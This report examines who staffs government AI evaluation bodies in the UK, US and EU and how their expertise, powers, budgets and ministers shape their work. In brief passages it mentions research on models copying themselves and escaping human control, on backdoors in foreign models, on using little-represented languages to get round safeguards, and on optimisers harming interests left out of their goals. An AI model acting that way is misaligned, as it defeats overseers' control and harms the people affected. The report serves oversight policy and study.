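# Who staffs government AI evaluation bodies, and how their mix of expertise shapes their work

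## Which government bodies evaluate AI and which panels advise them

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office. They draw on machine-learning researchers, security specialists, lawyers, policy officials and social scientists, and some also take advice from panels of outside experts. A body's mix of expertise might affect what it tests, what it publishes and how it deals with AI companies. It is hard to establish whether it does, mostly because the bodies also differ in their legal powers, their funding and the politicians they answer to.

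### What an evaluation is, and why governments wanted their own

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In 2026, for example, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use such results to estimate how long it has between a worrying skill first appearing in a closed model and the same skill appearing in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

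In 2023 very few people outside the AI companies could evaluate a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most evaluations took place inside the companies, and nobody else could verify the results. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave this as one reason for building the British government's own testing body. The companies' tests also followed no common standard. Some tests need secret knowledge that only a government has. To judge whether a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know what real help would look like. Ministers also needed to understand the technology to write sensible rules for it.

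The department said the new institute's tests would not certify any system as safe, and that the institute would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (the "UK institute" from here on) is the oldest of the three bodies. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and took its current name in February 2025.

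Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up. The department merged with the business department, and digital policy returned to the culture department, according to *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (Civil Service World, 2026). AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). It is not clear which of the three is now responsible for the institute.

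Money has been less of a problem. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not state over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The institute lacks legal power, so its staff can test leading models before public release ("pre-deployment access") only because the companies agree to it. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this lack of power among ten gaps in British AI safety arrangements. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The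 Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, had made much the same complaint in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group rated the UK institute's technical capacity as world-class but wanted a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

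### The US centre

The American body (the "US centre") has had three names since it started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has traditionally worked on measurement.

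NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's current duties. The centre is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, but its remit does not let it force a company to hand over a model. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for backdoors and hostile influence, tracks US progress against competitors, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

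The centre's founding budget was small, at $10 million for 2024/25. That figure is two years old, so it is a poor guide to what the centre can afford now.

### The AI Office

The AI Office is different because it is a regulator. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission, which launched it in early 2024 with €46.5 million in set-up funding. For its first two years it could only deal with companies informally. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026.

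Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, takes these powers in the order in which the Office would normally use them. Under Article 91 of the Act it can demand technical documents and information about a model. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, and the company has to provide access, including to source code if the Office asks for it. Article 93 covers what happens when an evaluation turns up something bad: the Office can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. (A company that merely withholds information or access faces a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million.)

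### The other bodies, and what the first ones had in common

Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, Canada set aside C$50 million, and France planned an AI evaluation centre. South Korea, India and Australia have since added institutes.

Most later writing on these bodies takes its vocabulary from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The "first wave" consists of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which all took shape under the influence of the Bletchley summit. Araujo and colleagues found that the three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to the institutes' work, which also included research, standards and international cooperation. Araujo and colleagues excluded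 the AI Office from the first wave because the office had a much broader mandate and could regulate.

The UK institute and the US centre still match the 2024 description in being technical, part of government and without regulatory powers. Their focus on safety has changed, more in Washington than in London. At Bletchley, governments defined the problem to include dangers that are hard to predict because nobody fully understands the models. The US centre's remit concentrates on demonstrable risks, which leaves less room for those dangers, at least on paper. It also includes work on foreign competition, which was not in the 2024 description. The UK institute also dropped "safety" from its name, but in mid-2026 its research areas still included whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people could keep control of a model that does not, and whether models could copy themselves.

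Araujo and colleagues also recorded two criticisms that were already being made in 2024, both partly about who works at the institutes. Some critics thought the institutes had specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias. Others worried that a close relationship with industry, though productive, could compromise the institutes' impartiality.

### Staff, panel members and their backgrounds

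Staff at evaluation bodies design the tests, run them and write up the results. Panel members have jobs elsewhere, often in universities, and give advice part-time. Counting the two groups together would be a mistake, because a famous professor on a panel may have much less to do with a given test than a junior engineer whose name never appears in public.

The UK institute has an advisory board of people from national security and machine learning, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also chairs an international review of the science of AI safety, which the British government commissioned in 2023. Academics write the review, summarising existing research rather than testing models, and representatives of the participating countries advise on it. The UK institute was to house its secretariat.

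The division between staff and advisers is less clear in Brussels than in London, where employees carry out evaluations. The AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Such an alert is grounds for an evaluation, and the Office may appoint members of the same panel to carry it out.

Comparisons of expertise usually distinguish four backgrounds. *Technical* staff are the researchers and engineers who design, build or run evaluations, though each body defines this group differently, so headcounts are not strictly comparable. *Legal* staff work out what the body may demand and negotiate terms with companies. The AI Office particularly needs them because it can make a company's promises about a systemic risk binding, through a procedure that Christoph likens to the one in EU competition law. *Policy* officials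 turn findings into advice for ministers and deal with other governments. *Ethics and social science* includes philosophers, psychologists, economists and others who study how AI affects people and institutions. Work that examines a system's effects in use as well as the model itself is often called "sociotechnical", a word the British government used in 2023 for part of the institute's job.

Those four leave out two important kinds of expertise. One is security, which includes knowledge of how attackers break into computers, how pathogens spread, or how intelligence agencies work. A government that builds its own testing body partly because it holds secrets will want people with this knowledge on its staff.

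The other is measurement science, the study of what can be concluded from a test score and how uncertain it is. For example, "uplift" is how much better a person does at some task with an AI model's help than without it. Measuring it is closer to running a clinical trial than to writing software, because evaluators have to recruit enough participants, give only some of them the model, and choose a task that resembles the dangerous one without being dangerous. The US centre asked for public comment on a draft about this problem, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

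Some people's careers fit more than one of the six categories, so any table of an expertise mix depends on choices about where to place them. Jade Leung had a technical title in mid-2026, as the UK institute's chief technology officer, but had previously led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and could count as technical or as security.

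### Why the effect of expertise is hard to isolate

Suppose, as an invented example, that the US centre employed many security specialists and hardly any social scientists, and that most of its publications were about cyberattacks. Several things could explain this pattern besides the specialists choosing the subject they knew. Each of these other causes is a *confounder*, meaning that it could explain an effect credited to the mix of expertise.

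The centre's mandate, which names cybersecurity as a priority, is the most obvious alternative explanation for the match between its staffing and its publications. A manager with that mandate would hire security specialists and commission cyber tests even if the specialists had no say in what to study.

A body's budget also affects what it studies. Staff at the UK institute have run large-scale experiments on how AI models persuade people and published the results in *Science*. A body with a much smaller budget might skip such work even if it employed many psychologists.

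A body's legal powers may also affect whom it hires. When the British government planned its tests of societal impacts such as discrimination and psychological harm in 2023, it expected some of them to rely on usage data and incident reports from after a model's release. Companies hold much of that data. A body without the legal power to demand it may have little for social scientists to do, and so may not hire any. In that case, the lack of legal power would explain why the body has no social scientists and produces no studies of societal impact.

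Ministers also intervene directly. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the pair. With a cyber official helping to run the centre, a lean towards cyber would not be surprising, whoever its staff were. British ministers shape the UK institute's output too. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. It also committed the institute to publishing details of new international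 standards before the next G20 meeting.

The best evidence of how staffing shapes a body's work would come from one whose staff changed while its mandate, budget, powers and ministers stayed the same, but such cases are rare. Between June 2025 and October 2026, the US centre changed its name twice and, if The Information's report is right, gained two managers from the White House, so a change in its output over those months could have any of several causes.

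## Arguments about what expertise an evaluation body needs

Most arguments about how to staff these bodies date from 2021 to 2024, when governments were still planning them or had just begun to hire. Almost everyone in the debate wants a mix of engineers and non-engineers, but they disagree about which expertise governments lack most and who should choose what to test.

### The case for AI researchers

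In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became the UK institute, its new chair, Ian Hogarth, argued that the government needs people who can build and run tests of AI models. He reasoned that more capable models may make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, and that the government can't tell how much easier without testing them. If it has nobody who can do so, it must accept the companies' own results, which leaves the companies "marking their own homework". Hogarth reported that in June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed about 1,500 civil servants, including one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job.

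Two years earlier, Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, had described what a government loses in that position. If officials cannot check a technical claim themselves, companies may become their only source on what the technology can do, and can then shape the rules to suit themselves. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, gave more practical reasons for building the capacity in-house. Government staff could fit their measurements to the questions policymakers had, reuse the same tools later, and advise other departments. (Clark worked at the AI company Anthropic, so the proposal did not come only from the industry's critics.)

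Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, argued that governments need technical people at every stage, from setting priorities to turning them into checkable requirements and enforcing those requirements. They cited the Boeing 737 as an example of what happens without this expertise. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not fully grasp how risky a piece of flight-control software was and classed it as low-risk. The software therefore escaped closer scrutiny, and it later played a part in fatal crashes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledged that limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The example fits their argument slightly awkwardly, because the FAA already employed engineers. Those engineers lacked knowledge of one particular system, which hiring more people with the right degrees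 would not necessarily have supplied.

The homework metaphor also conflates two problems. Companies might mark themselves generously, or the government might not know the subject well enough to mark them. Hiring researchers fixes the second problem, but it helps with the first only if the researchers are independent of the companies. Their independence is a concern because so many of them used to work there. Skilled staff also need the right model to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which evaluators test one version of a model and the public gets another that behaves differently.

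Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress in combined years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total rose from three years to more than 50 in eleven weeks, and to 150 by the end of October, according to Hogarth's second progress report (2023). This measure would not count a psychologist's thirty-year research career.

### The case for wider expertise

Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, answered the first progress report in September 2023. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they agreed that the government needed a great deal of technical expertise but objected to treating it as a sufficient foundation.

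One of their arguments draws on past design failures. Car engineers assumed that men's and women's bodies were equally vulnerable and designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. The designers of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, failed to make them accurate on darker skin, so during the COVID pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients.

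The British government wanted the Bletchley summit to discuss people who might use AI to cause "significant harm", and systems that might escape "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger also asked which technical experts had the training to say what makes a harm significant, or whose values were meant.

Their picture of the Taskforce was a little too narrow. Its advisory board included a family doctor, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation, were joining on secondment to develop social evaluations. The UK AI Safety Institute later hired a cognitive neuroscientist to lead its work on societal impacts. Still, Hogarth's recruiting appeal was aimed almost entirely at technical people.

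Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a social scientist, made a bolder claim the same year in Science's *AI safety on whose terms?*. They held that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, including potential ones, which would cover the future catastrophes that technical researchers tend to regard as their own subject. Lazar gave part of the reasoning at a Stanford workshop that November. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports Lazar's view that setting a goal like "safety" requires an understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power, as well as deep technical work. For instance, a safeguard could pass every laboratory test and still fail because a company in a hurry switched it off.

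One argument at the same workshop for including more people was mathematical and came from technical AI safety. Suppose someone cares about *n* features of the world but can only give a machine a goal that covers *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising the incomplete goal will eventually produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad for that person, because it takes resources from the features outside the goal to improve the ones inside it. Hadfield-Menell then suggested treating the features as the concerns of different people. The mathematics stays the same, so anyone whose concern the designers leave out ends up worse off than before, not just without the benefits.

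Some of the audience doubted how well the proof fits real systems. It treats the features as independent, and its conclusion may not follow if they tend to rise and fall together. Applying the proof to evaluation bodies also assumes that companies would train their models hard to pass whatever a government tests, which could make the untested harms worse. Companies may not try that hard when the tests are voluntary and failing one carries no penalty.

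The US centre received more specific advice on 13 September 2024, when its leadership and staff attended a listening session with people from 15 universities, research groups and civil-society organisations. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to anyone. One participant said that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on how the model interacts with people and its surroundings. The group wanted anthropologists and linguists to help design tests. Evaluators who miss the nuances of a less widely represented language may also miss ways to use that language to get around a model's safeguards. Participants also suggested including experts on surveillance and resource extraction, who might extend evaluations beyond testing models, as far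 as the mining of minerals for AI hardware.

Nelson moderated the session, and the research institute Data & Society took part. Four months earlier, its researchers Oduro and Kneese (2024) had urged the US government, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, to advertise jobs for people with purely humanities or social-science backgrounds, without also asking for technical skills. So the session is better read as a fuller statement of an existing position than as independent support for it.

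### Do the historical examples show that engineers fail alone?

The crash-test example is weaker than Vallor and Luger suggested. In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared men's and women's crash injuries. After adjusting for speed and other factors, women were 20 to 28 percent more likely than men to die in a given crash and 37 to 73 percent more likely to be seriously injured, according to ETSC's *US study says vehicle choice and crash differences help explain greater injury* (2021). But much of the extra risk came from the vehicles women drove and the kinds of crash they were in, according to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021). For example, men were more often in the vehicle that struck the other.

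Some of the gap between women and men remained. Autoblog (2021) reported that in vehicles of similar size, women were still twice as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury and two and a half times as likely to suffer a moderate leg injury. Consumer Reports' *Crash test bias* blames decades of deadly design choices on the lack of a dummy modelled on an average woman. The IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* warns that such a dummy would not automatically fix the problem.

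The IIHS study supports Vallor and Luger in one respect. Its researchers got a better answer by looking at how people use cars, including who drives which cars and who collides with whom. But they were vehicle-safety researchers, and they did not need a sociologist to suggest this approach.

Hospitals kept using pulse oximeters after researchers reported that the devices were less accurate in Black patients. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall reporting the problem in 1990, when they found the devices almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients. Another group had reported a similar fault in 1987, according to *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*. Manufacturers had validated the devices on too few Black patients, and US rules still did not require a diverse test group when the Federation of American Scientists published *An Overdue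 Fix for Pulse Oximeters*. Hewlett-Packard had openly discussed equitable design when it made an oximeter in the 1970s, but the makers of later models would not share their calibration data, according to an article reproduced by UMBC.

In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory approved a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes the disaster and the 1938 law that followed, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Chemists already knew how to test for poison, and the law gave companies a reason to do it.

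In all these cases, people measured the wrong thing or measured it on the wrong people. Someone outside the design team might have noticed sooner, but that person could have been a doctor or a statistician as easily as an ethicist. People did notice the problem with the oximeters, but they lacked the power to make anyone act. Advocates also picked these cases because they were failures, so we can't tell from them how often engineers working alone succeed or how often mixed teams fail. The same is true of the Boeing example on the other side.

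Oduro and Kneese give a better example in two crashes of self-driving cars during public testing. Accident investigators concluded that both cars had appropriate safety features, but that the human operators used them rarely or hesitantly. A test of the car alone would not have revealed this. Finding it requires expertise in how people behave around machines, which is narrower than "the humanities and social sciences" but well outside machine learning.

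The argument about values doesn't depend on any of these cases. It is right that machine-learning training doesn't qualify anyone to decide which harms matter most, but a philosophy degree doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that for the public either. At most, an ethicist on staff makes colleagues more likely to notice that they are making such a choice and refer it to someone accountable.

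Who makes the choice can matter. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. Valenzuela and Harding report that the public's rules differed significantly from Anthropic's. A model tuned on the public's rules performed just as well and showed slightly less bias.

### Security specialists, measurement scientists and lawyers

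Governments seem to have accepted the case for security specialists most readily. Three of the Taskforce's first seven advisers were serving national-security officials, including the director of GCHQ. The Taskforce also hired Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, to study how frontier models might change cyber risks. An AI researcher can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but may lack the knowledge, some of it secret, needed to judge whether that code would be useful against a real target.

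Security specialists also have blind spots. Vallor and Luger pointed out that the easiest way into a computer system is often to fool the person using it. Attendees at the listening session thought discussion of AI safety had concentrated on national security and cybersecurity, and they asked the US centre to look at harms from current uses too, such as biased language models and failures of AI in water systems. A body that relies on classified knowledge can also publish less about how it reached its conclusions.

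*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of measurement science. It borrows a framework with four levels from political science. The first level is a broad idea, such as "text that demeans social groups". The second is an explicit definition of which groups and which patterns of language count, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. The third is the instruments, which might be instructions for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts. The fourth is the scores. Evaluators then check all four levels. For example, a colleague might notice that the definition leaves out common slurs, which would make the scores too low however carefully the annotators worked.

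Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers tend to skip the second level, which hides choices about meaning inside the instruments. Writing the definition separately lets people debate it even if they can't read the code. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the same difference in habits. Social scientists ask whether a test captures the abstract concept it is meant to measure, while computer scientists more often ask whether a system meets a metric they have already chosen.

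Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new model puts hospitals at risk of cyberattack, and the evaluators report that it solved 70 percent of a set of hacking puzzles. That number may be accurate and still not answer the minister's question. This seems to be the best-supported argument for wider expertise, because it explains how a competent and careful technical team could still go wrong. But it is an argument for a skill, which computer scientists can learn. Wallach and most of the co-authors worked at Microsoft Research.

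Fewer people have argued that evaluation bodies need lawyers, and the case for them depends on what a body is allowed to do. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute itself to be able to block unsafe releases. A body with that power has to write requirements that survive legal challenges from well-funded companies. *Certified Safe* describes one way to do this, adapted from how the FAA certifies aircraft. The regulator sets specific requirements, the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one, and the regulator checks the results before allowing a release.

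Lawyers could not run that process alone, since someone has to judge whether an experiment proves what the company says it does. Reuel and colleagues make a similar point about liability. To show that a developer was negligent, an investigator has to know what good practice looked like at the time. At the AI Office, then, the case for legal expertise and the case for technical expertise support each other. The case for legal expertise is much weaker in London and Washington, where lawyers can negotiate access but have little to enforce.

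### Could contractors supply what is missing?

The mix of expertise on a body's staff might matter less if the body can buy expertise when it needs it. The Taskforce did this often, and had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023. Its early partners included the research organisation RAND, as well as ARC Evals and Redwood Research for technical tests. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) includes an option in which the US government has no testing capacity of its own and relies on contractors, the UK institute, or regular interviews with AI company employees.

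Stix pointed out in 2021 that relying on outside experts is difficult because staff who know nothing about a subject can't ask them good questions. Whittlestone and Clark sensibly argued that outsiders can do much of the work, provided that the government sets the objectives and keeps the core data and tools. But few outside organisations could test models well, as Reuel and colleagues noted in 2024, and some of those that could had company ties. ARC Evals, for example, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic.

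People usually argue for in-house experts with technical staff in mind, but the argument applies equally to social scientists. A body made up of engineers can hire an anthropologist for three months, but may not know what to ask for or what to do with the answer. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) found in two case studies that researchers needed lasting relationships with policymakers, not just findings translated into policy language, to get sociotechnical work into AI governance. So a body can probably use contractors to run its tests, but still needs one or two people on staff who know which tests to buy.

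### What each case predicts

Whittlestone and Clark are among the few of these writers who made checkable predictions. They expected that if governments built no capacity of their own, companies would deploy harmful systems that surprised policymakers, and private money would fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests. The other predictions below are inferences from the writers' arguments. Each row describes what a body would do more of if it employed more of that kind of expert.

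| More of these staff | Topics | Methods | Publication | Dealings with companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Dangerous capabilities of frontier models | New tests that staff build and run themselves | Technical papers and reusable tools | Staff challenge companies' results and ask for deeper access |
| Social scientists and ethicists | Harms in current use, and who suffers them | Studies of users, work in more languages | Accounts of how tests worked and what companies changed afterwards | Outside groups get a say alongside companies |
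| Security specialists | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Simulated attacks, use of secret knowledge | Short summaries, with details held back | Private warnings to companies |
| Measurement scientists | No particular topic | Written definitions, checks that a test measures what it should | Fewer bare scores, more about uncertainty | Arguments over what a company's test really measures |
| Lawyers, in a body with powers | Whatever the law covers | Standard tests that a company would struggle to contest | Formal decisions, with trade secrets removed | Written demands, deadlines and penalties |

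The topics a body tests will not be enough to distinguish all of these. AI researchers and security specialists would both lead a body to test cyber skills, so whether it publishes its methods is a more useful clue. A body with many social scientists that tested only cyber and biological risks would be evidence against the wider case, unless its mandate excluded other topics. All five rows also assume that staff have some say in what they test. If ministers choose the topics, a change of staff should alter a body's methods but have little effect on what it tests.

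## Staff records: who works at the institutes

Checking those predictions properly would require a breakdown of each body's staff by background, which none of the three large bodies seems to have published. The UK institute distinguishes technical staff from other staff. The AI Office names the professions it employs but gives a number only for its safety unit. There is no reliable total for the US centre's staff.

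### The UK institute

In August 2025 the UK institute said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The figures from 2026 are less consistent with one another.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff alone, according to its *About* page. Its Research Unit had around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers in early 2026, according to its job advert *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the institute at "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which would mean it had lost more than half its staff in nine months. That almost certainly did not happen, and the newspaper probably mistook a count of technical staff for a count of all staff.

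Two totals from the institute's own job adverts are harder to reconcile. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed on 6 April 2026, gives a total of around 250. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, from June, gives approximately 200, with over 100 technical staff. Taken at face value, the August 2025 and June 2026 figures mean that non-technical staff fell from about 160 to under 100. Such a drastic cut doesn't match the institute's own account of the period. When the interim director left in August 2026, the institute thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth", according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

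The institute may have copied the staff totals from older text, which could explain part of the difference. In the April advert it still used the name "AI Safety Institute", which it had dropped fourteen months earlier. In the June advert it described its achievements as the work of "less than two years", when it was more than two and a half years old.

The totals may also cover different groups of people, for example by including or leaving out contractors and staff on loan. Similarly, the group of roughly 200 officials that a minister described to Parliament in February 2024 covered the department's AI policy directorate as well as the institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

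An estimated 200 to 250 people worked there in mid-2026, of whom a little over 100 were technical. The technical share was therefore roughly 40 to 50 percent, or slightly more, since "over 100" has no upper limit.

The count of technical staff gives a more consistent picture over time. The taskforce that became the institute had 14 researchers at one point in 2023, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The team had passed 30 technical researchers by about mid-2024, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. It then roughly tripled in a little over a year and seems to have grown more slowly since August 2025.

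### The AI Office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity".

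Virkkunen may have mentioned cyber skills first because of the question. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. The reply does not include the number of people in the unit with cyber skills.

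The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still lists an older total of more than 125 staff, the figure Transformer reported in autumn 2025. The Commission has edited the page since then, as it mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026, but apparently hasn't updated the staff figure. In autumn 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" suggests that it fell short.

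In July 2026, a few days before the Office's enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. This figure covers one unit, almost certainly the AI Safety unit, so it should be compared with Virkkunen's "over 40", not the 140. A few departures, vacancies or an out-of-date count could explain the small remaining difference.

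The headline also understates the size of the enforcement team. The AI Office has six units, including one for safety and another called Regulation and Compliance. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that these two units needed at least 200 staff between them. The whole Office, including the people who promote AI in robotics and health care, still has fewer staff than he said those two units needed.

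### The US centre

NIST gave no headcount when it described the US centre to an advisory committee in March 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls the centre "tiny" and reports that people have been leaving it.

Judging by its budget, the centre probably has a few dozen people at most on its own payroll, unless NIST pays for some of them from other funds. The centre still receives $10 million a year, the amount it started with and about an eighth of what the UK institute gets. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year including benefits and office space (an assumed figure, and probably a low one for AI researchers), the whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

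NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had 289 staff in 2026, after losing about 89 in a year, CyberScoop reported. The laboratory also works on AI, but it is separate from the centre, so this figure is not the centre's headcount. The losses do show the conditions in which the centre has been trying to hire. NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

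The centre gets much of its expertise from people it does not employ. In the March presentation, NIST (2026) described a taskforce on AI and national security that the centre chairs. The taskforce's other members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health. The centre also has agreements with outside organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. Some researchers may join as guests rather than federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

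The centre could therefore test a model's knowledge of pathogens without employing a biologist, so a staff list would understate the range of knowledge it can use. NIST ended the same presentation by asking its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

| Body | Date | Total staff | Technical or evaluation staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | August 2025 | About 250 | About 90 technical | Transformer |
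| UK institute | Early 2026 | Not given | About 120 in the Research Unit, including programme managers | AI Security Institute |
| UK institute | June 2026 | About 200 | Over 100 technical | AI Security Institute |
| AI Office | 2026, before August | Over 140 | Over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office | July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the evaluation unit | Stan |
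| US centre | November 2026 | "Tiny", on $10 million a year | No figure | ABC News |

### Why 36 percent and 29 percent are not comparable

In August 2025, 90 of the UK institute's 250 staff (36 percent) were technical. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff (29 percent) worked in the safety unit. These percentages don't show which body was more technical, because working in the safety unit is not the same as being technical staff.

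The British figure counts people by type of job across the whole institute, while the European figure counts all 40 people in the safety unit, whatever their job. Some of the 40 are not technical. Virkkunen said only that a majority were, which could mean as few as 21 people, or 15 percent of the Office. But the 40 also exclude technical staff in the other five units, who may well include some of the 27 technology specialists the Commission recruited for the Office in two rounds in 2024. The true technical share could therefore be much lower than 29 percent or quite a lot higher.

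The word "technical" also has two meanings. Virkkunen used it to describe people's backgrounds, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for a type of post. Its careers page describes a separate hiring process for technical roles, with skills tests that may include coding. A former physicist who writes policy in Brussels might therefore count as technical, but one who manages the budget in London presumably would not.

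The totals also cover different kinds of work. The AI Office gives grants, promotes the use of AI in hospitals and factories, and negotiates with other governments, none of which needs many evaluators. If the Commission moved the office's health unit to another department, the share of technical staff at the office would probably rise even though its evaluations stayed the same.

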